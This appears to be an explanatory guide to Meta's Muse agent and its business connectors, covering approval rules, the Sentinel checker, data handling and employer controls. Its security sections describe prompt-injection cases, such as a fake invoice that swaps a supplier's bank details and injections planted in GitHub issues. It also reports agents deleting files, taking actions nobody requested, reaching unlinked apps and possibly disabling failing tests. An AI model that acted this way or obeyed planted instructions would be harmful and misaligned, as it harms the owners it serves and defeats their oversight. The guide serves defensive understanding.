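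| Revise the draft | The presentation, and the partner's corrections in the chat | Changes to the same presentation | Editing rights to the design |

Muse only reads from Zoom, so a mistake at that stage can't damage the original recording, but it can spread to other tools. Suppose the bakery gives its budget as $15,000 and the transcript has $50,000. Muse copies the wrong figure into Notion and then builds a pitch around it. Neither partner may think to question the number once it appears on a slide in the studio's own typeface.

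The best place to catch this error is the Notion page, before Muse opens Canva, because the page is short and the partner was on the call. Muse could also put a recording timestamp beside each decision, so the partner could check the budget by listening to ten seconds of audio. If the partner had typed "15k" into Granola during the call, the notes would probably have had the right figure from the start.

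The studio might also ask Muse to read an old proposal in Dropbox and reuse its price list. That would save typing, but the studio would have to check the prices, which may be out of date.

The finished presentation stays in the studio's Canva account, where either partner can rewrite a slide by hand if they have editing rights. Sending it to the bakery is a separate action, and Meta has promised that Muse will ask first.

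## What can Muse do with accounts, code, projects and marketing email?

Muse can search a company's QuickBooks records for unusual expenses, according to Meta's announcement of the work connectors. Meta lists GitHub, Asana and Klaviyo in its October release notes but doesn't say what Muse does in them, so the best guide is what each service allows other software to do.

Press coverage doesn't provide the missing information. Pogorelec and Cross describe the finance features, but neither mentions trying them. Hutchinson repeats Alexandr Wang's statement that plumbers, farmers and grocery store owners already use Muse to find efficiencies in their businesses, but they could be doing that with email and a calendar alone.

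### QuickBooks

Foroudian writes that Muse can flag anomalies in QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting program, while it works towards a broad goal such as "run my business", so an owner may not have to ask for each check of the books. Meta has therefore publicly described Muse reading the books, though no reviewer has confirmed how well it does so.

According to Cross, an owner could have Muse review all transactions over $500 every week, compare them with earlier records and point out anything odd. The owner could also set a limit, such as 15% over the monthly budget for any category. With a software budget of $2,000, Muse would raise an alert once spending passed $2,300, either in Slack or in a draft email to whoever handles the firm's money. Cross doesn't give a source, but an agent that can read transactions and work on a schedule should be able to do these tasks.

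A check like this flags unusual expenses, many of which are legitimate, such as an annual insurance payment. It will miss a supplier who has overcharged by the same amount every month for two years, because the overcharge is part of the normal pattern. The $500 floor would also hide a forgotten $60-a-month subscription, which costs $720 a year. An owner could find such a subscription by separately asking for a list of all regular payments, whatever their size.

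Muse may be able to read much more than expenses. Google Workspace's *Streamline your finances by taking Intuit Quickbooks actions directly in Gemini* describes Intuit's official connector for Gemini, which is available to customers in the United States. The connector covers cash flow, outstanding invoices, and sales by customer or product. It also shows how old unpaid invoices and bills are, and can produce a profit and loss statement. Intuit lets Gemini do all this, but these functions aren't confirmed for Muse.

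The same goes for changing records in QuickBooks. In July, Intuit's *QuickBooks Expands Connector in Claude and Plugin in ChatGPT* announced that both were "moving beyond read-only access", with a sales process that runs from quote to payment and more ways to ask about payroll. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business* also lists payroll planning, reconciliation and the monthly close (finalising a month's accounts). Pogorelec's account of Muse mentions only reviewing the finances.

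Cross does suggest one kind of change: Muse could look in Dropbox or Box for the invoice behind an expense, then mark the expense as reconciled. This would be a risky shortcut because reconciling means checking the books against the bank statement, and an invoice only shows that a supplier asked for money. The firm may have paid a different amount, paid twice or not paid at all.

An owner who wants Muse to read QuickBooks data but not change it may not be able to set that limit on the sign-in page, because Intuit's standard permission for accounting data has long covered both. Connecting Muse through a QuickBooks login with fewer rights would be a firmer limit, if the firm's plan offers one.

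Errors written to the accounts can last longer than errors in reading them, because a wrongly categorised expense feeds into every later report and eventually the tax return. A misreading does little harm if someone checks the answer before acting on it. The bookkeeper is most likely to find a wrong entry, at the monthly close. QuickBooks keeps an audit log of changes, which should help trace the entry, and a firm can set a closing date and password to protect earlier periods.

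Cross also says Meta found internally that early users spent up to 20% less time on administrative work such as expense reconciliation and drafting. Pogorelec's report on the same announcement doesn't include the figure. Because the figure is given as "up to" 20%, it would be the best result, and the average could be much lower.

Besides QuickBooks, Muse can get financial data through its personal finance feature, which uses Plaid, a company that connects apps to people's bank accounts (McGuirk, 2026, *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse*). Plaid shows money moving in and out of an account, while QuickBooks shows how the business has recorded it. A sole trader who links both could ask Muse to compare them. But a trader who uses one card for both personal and business purchases will need to tell Muse which ones belong to the business.

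Intuit may want the partnership to do more than answer questions about expenses. Adams (2026), in *How Meta's Muse aids Intuit's push into small business banking*, describes Muse as embedded in QuickBooks, where it gives entrepreneurs fast access to financial services and payments. In Meta's release notes, by contrast, the user starts in Muse and connects QuickBooks, though both arrangements could exist. Intuit already lets Claude and ChatGPT users compare loans with those of similar businesses through QuickBooks Capital, its lending arm, so a similar feature in Muse would not be surprising.

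### GitHub

Muse can probably read code and issues on GitHub, but it is unclear whether the built-in connector can also propose code changes. Hutchinson and Meta's release notes name the connector without describing its features.

GitHub stores each project in a repository, which holds the files and a history of every change. An issue is a note about a bug or a request. To propose a change, a programmer normally makes a branch (a separate line of work), edits the files there and opens a pull request so others can review the edits. The change reaches the main version only when someone merges it.

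Other companies' GitHub connectors vary widely in what they can do. Atlassian's *Teamwork Graph Connector* copies information about repositories, issues, pull requests and commits (saved changes) into an index that people and agents can search. Sana, another AI product, can do far more, including creating branches, files, pull requests and whole repositories, according to Åkerman's *GitHub*. In between, Optimizely's *GitHub remote MCP connector* describes reading code and managing issues and pull requests through a server that GitHub runs. GitHub permits outside agents to propose code, so any restriction in Muse would be Meta's choice or the user's.

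A custom connector may also work, because people can control GitHub with typed commands. A user could give Muse a GitHub access token and ask it to fix a spelling mistake on the company website and submit the fix as a pull request. GitHub lets users restrict the token to one repository, choose read or write access, and set an expiry date. A read-only token for one repository is a sensible start.

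Meta also has a separate coding agent, Muse Code, and the personal agent's GitHub connector may not have the same abilities. The connector probably suits an owner who wants to know what a freelance developer finished this week better than a programmer who wants an agent to build a new feature.

A bad pull request mostly wastes a reviewer's time, since the live website doesn't change until someone merges it. Muse can do more damage if it can write straight to the main version, where one wrong line could stop customers from paying. GitHub lets a project's administrators require a review before any merge, but the review helps little if the owner doing it can't read code.

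Automatic tests are a second safeguard, but Åkerman's list for Sana also includes switching on and off workflows, the automated jobs that often run those tests. An agent that turned off a failing test might seem to have fixed the problem. Muse may not have this ability, and few small firms would have a reason to grant it.

Even read access carries some risk. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public repository, so a stranger could plant a prompt injection in one. Programmers also sometimes leave passwords or API keys in code by accident, and Muse could read them.

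### Asana

Asana keeps a list of a team's tasks, each with an owner and a due date. Muse can probably read these tasks, but whether it can change them is unconfirmed. Asana's API has long let outside apps create, edit and delete tasks. Anthropic describes the Asana connector for Claude as a way to "coordinate tasks, projects, and goals", which suggests that Claude can do more than read them.

With read access to Asana, Muse could list overdue tasks or prepare for a Monday meeting by summarising what changed last week. If it can also write, Asana would be a natural place to keep the steps of a longer plan. For example, an owner who gives Muse the goal of finding new customers could ask it to turn the plan into ten tasks spread over a month.

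Muse can't tell from Asana whether someone has done the work. A task can stay open for weeks after a designer finishes it, or an employee can mark it complete before finishing it. If the designer's file is in Dropbox, Muse could check there too, but many tasks don't produce a file.

Mistakes in Asana are usually easy to reverse because the team can see the task and correct it. The mistakes that matter are the ones people don't notice. For example, if Muse assigns an insurance renewal to someone who left the company in June, the task looks taken care of but nobody does it. A large batch of changes is also harder to undo than a single one. Before letting Muse move the dates on 200 tasks, the owner could ask it to move five and check the new dates with the people who have to meet them.

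### Klaviyo

Klaviyo stores customer records and sends marketing messages. *Klaviyo opens Composer beta & expands Customer Agent* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a system in which marketing and customer service share the same live customer data. A campaign is a message that a business sends to a chosen group, called a segment. A flow is a series of messages that Klaviyo sends automatically after an event, such as a customer abandoning an online shopping basket.

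On 9 September, the day after Meta launched Muse, Klaviyo made more than 260 MCP tools and 490 APIs available to outside agents, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's MarTech, AI & CX News* (2026). Muse may use only a handful of these functions. Reading campaign results and drafting new messages are the most likely, because they fit Meta's marketing example, although that example doesn't mention Klaviyo.

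Klaviyo also has its own agent, Composer, which does much of the same work. Laguilles reports that it reviews a business's current campaigns, flows and segments and ranks the areas that need attention. It can also draft campaigns and flows from a short brief, but sends nothing without approval (Touil, 2026, *Klaviyo Composer AI Drafts Campaigns, Sends Only After Approval*). Meta promises that Muse will also send nothing without approval. A shop that only wants help with its newsletter may therefore get little extra from Muse. Muse is more useful when the message depends on information outside Klaviyo, such as when the owner wants to exclude customers disputing an invoice in QuickBooks.

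Of the four tools, mistakes are hardest to undo in Klaviyo, because nobody can recall an email from 8,000 inboxes. Suppose a shop wants to offer a $10 discount to 600 customers who haven't bought anything for a year, but Muse selects the whole list. If 300 regular customers use the discount on things they would have bought anyway, the shop loses $3,000. Texts can cost even more, because US law lets recipients of some unlawful marketing texts claim $500 or more per message, so it matters whether everyone in the segment agreed to receive them.

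The owner can easily miss this kind of error when approving a campaign, because the wording may be perfect even though the segment is wrong. The number of recipients is the quickest thing to check. Flows need more care than campaigns, because approving a flow once also approves messages to people who haven't yet joined the list.

### Drafting a growth plan

QuickBooks could supply the sales figures and Klaviyo the campaign results for the growth plan in Meta's announcement, although Meta doesn't link the example to either tool. Shopify is another possible source. Cross describes Muse comparing a shop's Shopify sales with an earlier period and picking out slow-moving products that might need a promotion.

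The main difficulty is that Klaviyo and QuickBooks measure different things. Klaviyo credits a sale to an email if the customer buys within a set time after opening or clicking it. QuickBooks records the sale regardless of what led to it. Suppose QuickBooks shows $40,000 of sales in October and Klaviyo credits $12,000 to email. The $12,000 is already part of the $40,000, and some of those customers would have bought without the email. If Muse adds the two figures, or attributes the whole $12,000 to marketing, the plan will recommend too much email.

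Late data can also mislead an agent. SMTPedia, the site that published Touil's article, reported that Klaviyo's figures for deliveries, opens and clicks ran up to an hour late on Black Friday. An agent that checked a campaign soon after it went out could have concluded that nobody was reading it. For a growth plan, Muse should use complete months and show which service each number came from, so the owner can check the two or three figures that the advice depends on.

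### An illustration: three overdue invoices

This example uses invented businesses and numbers. It assumes that Muse can read unpaid invoices in QuickBooks and create tasks in Asana. The two services permit these actions, but nobody has confirmed that Muse can perform them.

The owner of a print shop asks Muse to chase late payments. Muse finds three overdue invoices in QuickBooks, calculates that they total $2,575, and opens an Asana task for the office manager to follow up in a week. It then drafts a reminder to each customer.

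| Invoice | Customer in QuickBooks | Amount | Days overdue | Recipient of Muse's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Lind Dental | $1,240 | 45 | Lind Dental |
| 1052 | Harbour Catering | $860 | 31 | Harbour Café |
| 1058 | Moss Books | $475 | 12 | Moss Books |

The second draft is addressed to the wrong business. QuickBooks has no email address for Harbour Catering, so Muse searched the shop's customer list in Klaviyo and picked the closest name, Harbour Café, a separate customer that owes nothing. If the reminder goes out, the café will learn about another firm's debt and the caterer won't hear from the shop.

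The owner has the best chance of catching this, because Muse asks before it sends anything. But a busy owner could easily approve the draft, because the amount and invoice number are correct and "Harbour" looks familiar. The office manager might notice if the Asana task lists the email address beside each customer's name. However, that task also lets everyone who can open the Asana project see who owes the shop money, even if they have no access to QuickBooks.

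The owner could prevent the error by telling Muse to use only the email address in the QuickBooks customer record, and to leave the recipient blank if there isn't one.

The bookkeeper could also match a payment to the wrong customer before Muse starts. Suppose Harbour Catering paid its $860 on time, but the bookkeeper recorded the payment under Harbour Café. Invoice 1052 would still look unpaid, and the true overdue total would be $1,715. Muse would copy the error into the total, the task and the reminder, and all three would agree with QuickBooks. The bookkeeper could catch it by noticing the café's unexplained $860 credit. Muse might also find it if the owner asks for a list of unexplained credits before it drafts any reminders.

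## What can Muse do without asking, and what needs approval?

Muse needs the user's approval to publish, send or spend anything. It can read from a connected tool without asking each time. It can probably make some edits without asking too, because Meta didn't mention edits when it promised that Muse would ask for approval.

Press accounts of the promise differ slightly. *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) limits it to publishing, sending and spending. Foroudian adds that all "critical actions" require explicit permission, but doesn't define the term. Gear Live (2026) wrote at launch that Muse asks before "sensitive actions", such as sending mail or buying something.

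### Do edits inside a connected tool count?

On a plain reading, the promise doesn't cover moving a file in Dropbox, because that doesn't publish, send or spend anything. Axios reports that Meta designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. A routine edit is probably one of these lower-risk tasks once the user has granted write access.

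A test by Columbus suggests the same. Columbus connected Muse to a Google Sheet and asked it to add a row about a business deal, which it did in nine seconds. The article doesn't mention an approval request, and nine seconds leaves little time to read one. But Columbus had asked for that exact edit. It is less clear whether Muse asks for approval when an owner gives it a broad goal and it decides on its own to change something.

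Some edits also have effects outside the tool, which makes the promise harder to apply.

| Action | Does the promise cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a Klaviyo campaign | Yes | Customers receive it |
| Posting a Canva design on Instagram | Yes | The public can see it |
| Editing a private Notion page | Probably not | Only people with access see the change |
| Editing a Notion page that is public on the web | Arguably | Visitors see the new text |
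| Reassigning an Asana task | Unclear | Asana normally notifies the new assignee, often by email |
| Moving a file out of a shared Dropbox folder | Probably not | Nothing goes out, but colleagues may lose access |
| Merging a code change on GitHub | Unclear | Some projects then update the live website automatically |

The promise doesn't mention deletion either, which can do more harm than an unwanted email. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that another agent, OpenClaw, deleted files after Yue gave it access to email.

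Meta uses a broader test in its guidance for Muse Wonder, a family of models for agents. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before any irreversible action. That would include permanently deleting a file. The French company Mistral goes further with its own agent, Work, which stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. Under that rule, all the edits in the table would need approval, and users would be interrupted much more often.

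### How Sentinel decides

Sentinel checks every request that Muse makes to an outside service, including edits. Gear Live quotes Meta's description: "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it." However, Sentinel can approve an action without asking the user.

When Muse proposes an action, such as adding a page in Notion, Sentinel checks for a policy (a stored rule about what Muse may do) that authorises it, according to SiliconANGLE. Sentinel can allow the action, block it, or send it to the user for a decision. David Singleton, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, has said that either the user or the system can give permission. Some actions may therefore go ahead under Meta's default rules, but it isn't clear which ones.

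According to Sheasha, Sentinel runs outside the area where the agent works, and the agent can't override it. An instruction to the agent, such as "always ask before sending email", would be less reliable because a language model can fail to follow it. *Authorization boundaries*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes an agent that destroyed months of someone's work during a freeze on changes. The freeze was only a written instruction to the model. The slides recommend a check in ordinary program code that can reject a request regardless of the model's output.

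Singleton has also said that approval requests go directly to the user and don't pass through the language model. A manipulated agent therefore shouldn't be able to reword a request or answer it for the user. Sheasha describes a separate set of models that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injection.

These checks concern permission more than accuracy. If the owner has allowed Muse to edit a price list in Notion, Sentinel has no obvious way to detect a wrong price.

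### Can the user approve something once?

Users can limit a permission to one task or a period of time. For example, an owner could let Muse read Asana all year but change due dates only during one reorganisation. Foroudian advises businesses to start with two or three read-only tools and keep approvals strict.

Muse can proceed with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, but it's unclear how broad such an approval can be. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Always allow" option for some personal ChatGPT accounts, which stops repeated prompts for the actions it covers. OpenAI doesn't offer the option for actions that need additional safety review, or as a lasting permission to members of workspaces that an organisation manages.

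If Muse lets an owner approve all future Klaviyo campaigns at once, Meta could still say that nothing goes out without approval, even though the owner would have approved the emails before anyone wrote them.

This matters most for work that Muse does while the app is closed. Hutchinson reports that the business connectors let owners set up flows that run in the background. According to the UT Austin slides, unattended systems "have no one to ask", so a scheduled job needs either permission in advance or a way to wait for an answer. For example, Muse could prepare a newsletter at 3 a.m., but without advance approval it should not send it until the owner agrees.

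### Sending a Klaviyo email, step by step

The steps below apply Meta's general description of Sentinel to the earlier example of a shop that wants to email a discount to 600 lapsed customers. They assume that Muse can create and send Klaviyo campaigns, which Meta hasn't confirmed.

1. The owner asks Muse to prepare the offer. Muse requests the customer data from Klaviyo, and Sentinel allows this because the owner has granted read access.
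2. Muse writes the email and saves it in Klaviyo as a draft. This is an edit, so Sentinel may allow it under an existing permission or ask first.
3. Muse requests that Klaviyo send the campaign. If the owner hasn't granted write access, Sentinel should block the request. If the owner has, sending should still need approval.
4. Sentinel shows the owner a request to approve the action. If the owner refuses, the draft stays in Klaviyo.
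5. If the owner agrees, Sentinel adds the access token and releases the request. Klaviyo then sends all 600 emails.

The owner sees an approval dialog before Muse acts. It isn't clear whether the dialog for a Klaviyo campaign would include the full text, the segment name or the number of recipients. If any of these is missing, the owner should open the draft in Klaviyo before approving it, because a single approval covers every recipient.

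The campaign could also change between approval and sending, especially if the owner approves it in the evening for the next morning. The UT Austin slides recommend tying approval to a digest, a short code calculated from the exact content. If anyone changes the email or the segment, the digest no longer matches and the system must ask for approval again. Meta may do something similar, but this isn't clear from its public description of Sentinel.

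After the campaign goes out, the owner can look it up in Muse's audit trail, which records what the agent has done and plans to do. The record would help explain a mistake.

### Why work documents increase the risk of prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as the same kind of text. People can usually tell that a sentence in a supplier's invoice isn't an order from their boss, and models often can too, but not reliably. The security company Security Arsenal calls a hijacked agent a "confused deputy", meaning that a stranger has tricked it into using its authority.

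Work connectors expose Muse to more text from people outside the firm. A client may be able to edit a shared document in Dropbox or Notion. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send it an invoice, and strangers can post issues in a public GitHub repository. Keeping Muse away from this material would defeat much of the purpose of connecting the tools.

Suppose a fake invoice contains hidden instructions to replace a supplier's bank details in the firm's records. Muse would need approval to pay the supplier, but changing the record is only an edit. If Muse can edit supplier records and Sentinel allows the change, the owner might later approve a genuine payment that goes to the wrong account. Calling the supplier on a number the firm already has would catch the change.

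Meta published its *Agents Rule of Two* in October 2025, almost a year before it launched Muse. Under this guideline, an agent shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval, if it needs three abilities in one session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Muse has all three if an owner connects it to email and QuickBooks and lets it send messages. The approval step is therefore central to its security, and edits made without approval deserve particular care.

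Users can also give Muse specific messages without giving it access to the whole inbox, as *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) describes. A forwarded invoice could still contain hidden instructions, but an agent manipulated by them would have far less mail to search.

### What tests and early use found

In tests before the launch, prompt injection sometimes got past Muse's guardrails, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet that drew on analyses by DeepStation. In some trials the agent also reached private photo libraries and sensitive personal records. Mathrubhumi links those incidents to untrusted material, but an ordinary mistake by the agent could have had the same result.

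Meta has acknowledged problems in general terms. Sheasha writes that letting the agent work unattended in employees' inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Meta then strengthened Muse using what it learned from employees' use, simulated attacks and outside researchers. Sheasha still expects it to make mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones.

At launch, Meta opened a public reward programme that pays up to $300,000 for reports of security flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user. The size of that reward suggests Meta thinks such attacks are still possible and wants to hear about them first.

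Problems continued after the launch. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Some employees had received messages about requests they hadn't made or orders they hadn't placed. Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the information.

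Reuters, which published Paul's article, also worked with outside testers who got Muse to read messages from an app the user hadn't linked through a connector. Muse used broader device permissions from its initial setup. So turning off a connector may not stop Muse from reading that service's information on the user's phone or computer. Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

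Meta also added clearer safety warnings to Muse after a researcher disclosed a flaw in the Mac app, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

### Do people read what they approve?

Asking for approval protects users only if they read the request, and people often stop reading prompts that appear all day. Meta executives told Axios that constant requests can lead people to approve them reflexively. They gave no figures, so it's hard to say how often Muse users do this.

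An owner who gets 40 approval requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each will lose 20 minutes. If Muse asks about only the five most serious actions, reading the requests carefully takes two and a half minutes. This is a good reason not to require approval for every edit, as long as Meta correctly identifies the most serious actions.

Microsoft recommends putting controls where the agent can't reach them, and argues that the safest platform isn't the one with the most approval steps. Sentinel fits that advice and can block a forbidden action even when the user isn't paying attention. It helps less with actions the user is allowed to approve, such as sending a well-written email to the wrong customers. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does.

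Meta has added a separate check for advertising. According to Cross, new campaigns that Muse creates stay paused in Ads Manager, Meta's advertising tool, until someone activates them by hand. An owner could use Klaviyo similarly by asking Muse only to prepare drafts, then checking the recipients and pressing send in Klaviyo. If the settings allow it, the owner could also withhold Muse's permission to send, so that Muse couldn't send the drafts even if it ignored the request.

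## What happens to business data, and can an employer control the link?

By default, Meta may use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models, and those interactions can include text from a company's files. Each user can turn this off. Meta hasn't announced a way for an employer to turn it off for them, because Muse accounts belong to individuals.

### Where a fetched file goes

If an employee asks Muse to find the payment terms in a supplier's contract in Dropbox, the original stays there and Muse copies the file, or at least its text, to the employee's virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Sheasha calls this machine the "system of record" for everything a user puts in Muse. According to XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), files remain there between sessions, even though the same machine doesn't run continuously. The article cites an independent observation of about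 100 GB of storage, an amount Meta hasn't guaranteed. Many small firms could each fit their entire document archive in that space.

Some of the contract's text also leaves the machine. XenoSpectrum explains that the language model may run outside the user's virtual machine, in which case Muse has to send the text to the model's servers. Sheasha writes that Muse sends out limited data for this purpose and for telemetry (technical information about how the software is working). The same would apply to ledger entries, because to look for odd expenses in QuickBooks, the model has to read the amounts and the names of the people the firm paid.

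TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions for Muse to make hourly updates to its pages of notes on the user and the people the user deals with. The pages are based on chats, messages and emails, and can include how two people met or what they argued about. They also cover people who have never used Muse. TIME doesn't mention documents or accounts as sources, but a supplier's emails alone could give Muse enough for a page on the supplier's sales manager. Meta didn't dispute the findings, and said Muse remembers what users choose to share about others so that it can be a helpful assistant.

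One question about a contract can therefore leave several copies behind.

| Copy | Where it is | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The original contract | Dropbox | Deleting it in Dropbox |
| Any file Muse saved | The user's virtual machine | Asking Muse to delete it, then checking in Muse's file browser |
| Muse's notes about the supplier | The user's virtual machine | Telling Muse to forget them |
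| Muse's answer | The chat | Unclear, because "forget" may leave messages in place |
| Text that Meta has already used for training | Meta's own systems | Probably nothing, because opting out is likely to affect only later use |

TIME found that Muse's "forget" command doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information, and that Muse is instructed not to point this out. An employee who uses the command to remove a client's details should also check the chat for them.

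### How long Meta keeps it

Meta's launch post gives no time limit for deleting data from a user's machine. Files that Muse has already saved may remain there after the user disconnects Dropbox. A firm that has promised a client to delete all documents when a project ends would also have to delete the copies in each employee's Muse, and it might not know which employees have any.

Companies that buy software for work often sign an agreement that limits what the supplier may do with their data and sets a date for deleting it. There is no sign that Meta offers one for Muse. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' legal documents, recorded an update to Meta's Commercial Terms on 9 September, the day after the launch, but the update only added Muse to a navigation menu. Since Muse for Small Business seems to be the ordinary agent with extra skills, the consumer terms probably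 apply to a firm's accounting records as well.

The July version of Meta's general privacy policy gave no retention period for data from people's interactions with Meta's AI, according to ConductAtlas. That version predates Muse, so an owner should check the current terms in the app before linking any data that must legally be deleted by a deadline.

### Training, and what Muse learns from use

Meta says users can opt out of having their "interactions" used for training, and *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) confirmed in late September that the default setting allows this use. Axios wrote at launch that Meta can use queries to its models unless the user switches this off. Under either wording, the default could cover more than what the user types. When Muse reads a contract, it sends the text to the model, so a confidential clause may count as part of the interaction.

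The safest time to opt out is before linking the first work account. Each Muse user in a firm has to change the setting individually, and the owner can only ask whether they have.

According to TIME, Muse's agents also have instructions to share what they learn after removing names and other identifying details. Meta said it uses these lessons to improve the product and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another. It's unclear whether the training opt-out stops this sharing.

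TIME's example of such a lesson is about when Muse's nudges are most persuasive, which is harmless to a business once the user's name is removed. But removing names protects people's identities better than it protects trade secrets. If Muse learned from a caterer's records how the caterer prices weddings, the method would be just as valuable to a competitor without the caterer's name. There is no evidence that Muse shares lessons of this kind.

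### Does business data reach Meta's advertising systems?

In its launch post, Meta promises that Muse won't share conversations, or any data on the user's machine, with Meta's ad systems. The promise covers files and ledger entries that Muse has fetched and stored there.

The promise has less effect when the user sends the data to an advertising tool. Muse can connect to a Meta ad account, and advertisers have long been able to upload customer lists to Meta to find those people on Facebook and Instagram. If Muse can build a campaign audience from 2,000 Klaviyo addresses, a shop owner who asked it to do so would be instructing it to put those addresses into the ad system.

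Owners can also confuse Muse with Meta AI, the company's older assistant. In August, Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported that Meta's privacy policy lets it use data from business Google accounts linked to Meta AI to train models and target ads. Fried found that some of Muse's protections don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or its own app. If an owner connects the same sales spreadsheet to both assistants, quite different terms could apply to the data in each.

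Meta has a commercial reason to keep its promise, since few people would hand their email and accounts to an agent they thought was supplying data to an advertising business. Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to make money from small transaction fees instead. But privacy cases against the company, none of which concerned Muse, give people reason to doubt the promise. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reports that Facebook settled charges in 2011 that it had shared information after telling users they could keep it private. The US Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement, and accused it of further violations in 2023.

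Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, wrote in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that many people suspect Muse is another way for Meta to gather personal data. Nobody has published evidence that Muse data has reached the ad systems, but outsiders can't easily check because the separation happens inside Meta.

### What Surfshark's count of 31 data types means

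Muse lists 31 types of data in its privacy disclosures, which put it second in a comparison of AI apps by Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software (Ofonagoro, *Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison*, 6 October 2026).

Disclosures of this sort list the categories of data an app may collect, such as contacts, location or purchase history in Apple's App Store. A high count shows that Meta allows itself to collect many kinds of information, which is unsurprising for an agent that handles email, shopping and health. An app that only answers questions has less reason to list so many.

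The count doesn't measure how much data Meta collects from any one person, how long it keeps the data or whether it trains models on it. A single entry, such as Apple's "other user content" category, could cover one note or a firm's entire contract archive. Developers also fill in Apple's disclosures themselves, so a careful company may list more types than a careless one that collects the same data. For a business deciding whether to link QuickBooks, the training setting and the deletion rules matter more than whether the count is 31 or 21.

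### Muse Confidential VM

Meta plans to offer a version of the virtual machine, called Muse Confidential VM, that Meta can't read. It says it will encrypt the whole machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. This implies that Meta can technically read the data on today's machines, whatever its internal rules allow.

At launch, Meta aimed to release the confidential version before the end of 2026. Fried described it in late September as coming soon, but it was still unavailable when TIME published its article on 6 October. Until a user sees the option in the app and turns it on, it is safest to assume that the ordinary arrangement applies.

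Business data is hard to keep encrypted because a language model can't work on encrypted text. Cloud companies usually use processors that encrypt a program's memory so that even the server's owner can't read it. Meta would need this protection on both the user's machine and the servers that run the model, or a contract would lose its protection as soon as Muse read it. Meta has some experience with this because it already offers what it calls private processing for AI features in WhatsApp.

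A confidential machine would suit a sole trader who doesn't want Meta to see the firm's books. But it could leave an employer worse off, because Meta would be unable to show the employer what an employee's Muse had stored.

### What an employer can see

Meta took only a day to fix the Mac app flaw that Patrick Wardle disclosed in September, but Columbus argued that companies had a separate, more lasting problem. Employees can install Muse, link it to work email or other business services, and let it act with their own access, while the company's security staff have no central view of this.

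Muse's audit trail is only for the individual user. Columbus looked for an equivalent for employers and found three things missing:

- a console where an IT administrator could see or change the settings of the company's Muse users
- a way to export Muse's activity to the systems in which security teams collect their logs
- a link to data-loss prevention software, which detects confidential material as it leaves a company

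Meta's launch documents didn't describe any of these, and none appeared in the product when Columbus tested it. Meta didn't respond to questions before the article came out.

The same test showed how quickly business records can build up in a personal account. From a 79-word request, Muse built a working tracker for sales deals, with a table and colour-coded stages. Six more requests added features such as data analysis and file import, and the tracker rejected invalid numbers. An employee could make something like this in an afternoon, and colleagues might depend on it. But Columbus used a personal Google account with no company systems attached, so the test doesn't show whether a company's existing controls would have caught the activity. It also doesn't show how many employees use Muse this way.

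Meta doesn't seem to have added administrator controls when it turned to business users. None of the four items in the release notes of 7 October is an administrator tool, and Foroudian reported a day later that Muse had no shared team licence. A later version could have changed this. Meta can build such controls, since its Horizon services for workplace headsets require customers to set up managed accounts with administrators. But it launched Muse as a consumer product, which only the individual user controls.

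### What an administrator can do from the other side

An employer can't manage Muse, but it can manage the accounts that Muse connects to. When an employee links a work tool through OAuth, the tool's records should show which app received access and who granted it. The controls below are long-standing, though the details depend on the plan and may change.

**GitHub** gives organisations some of the firmest controls. Owners can require their approval before an outside app reaches private repositories, and GitHub turns this restriction on by default for new organisations. Owners can also require approval for narrower access tokens and block the older, broader kind, which closes off much of the custom connector route.

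**Dropbox** lets administrators of team accounts see which apps members have linked and block apps. It also records activity in the team's account.

Asana and Notion let administrators restrict which apps members can connect, but mostly on their more expensive plans. A five-person firm on a basic Notion plan may have to rely on a written rule and on occasionally checking the list of connections.

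In all four tools, an administrator can also limit what the employee can open. The same limits apply to Muse, even if nobody has noticed the link.

### What blocking a connector leaves open

An employee can get company data into Muse without a connector. They could paste a contract into the chat, forward it by email, or have Muse sign in to a work tool's website with its own browser. In the last case, the company would see an ordinary login from an unfamiliar computer. Some firms already block such logins by accepting only devices they manage.

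Columbus reports that Muse's Mac app can read files on the computer with the user's permission. Dropbox often keeps copies of a team's files in an ordinary folder on each employee's Mac, so the app could still read those files even if an administrator blocked Muse in the Dropbox console. To prevent this, the company would have to stop employees from installing the Muse app on work computers.

An office firewall gives an employer limited control over the link. Once an employee has linked Dropbox, the files travel from Dropbox's servers to Meta's without crossing the company's network. The company could block Muse's website in the office, but the employee could still open the app on a phone.

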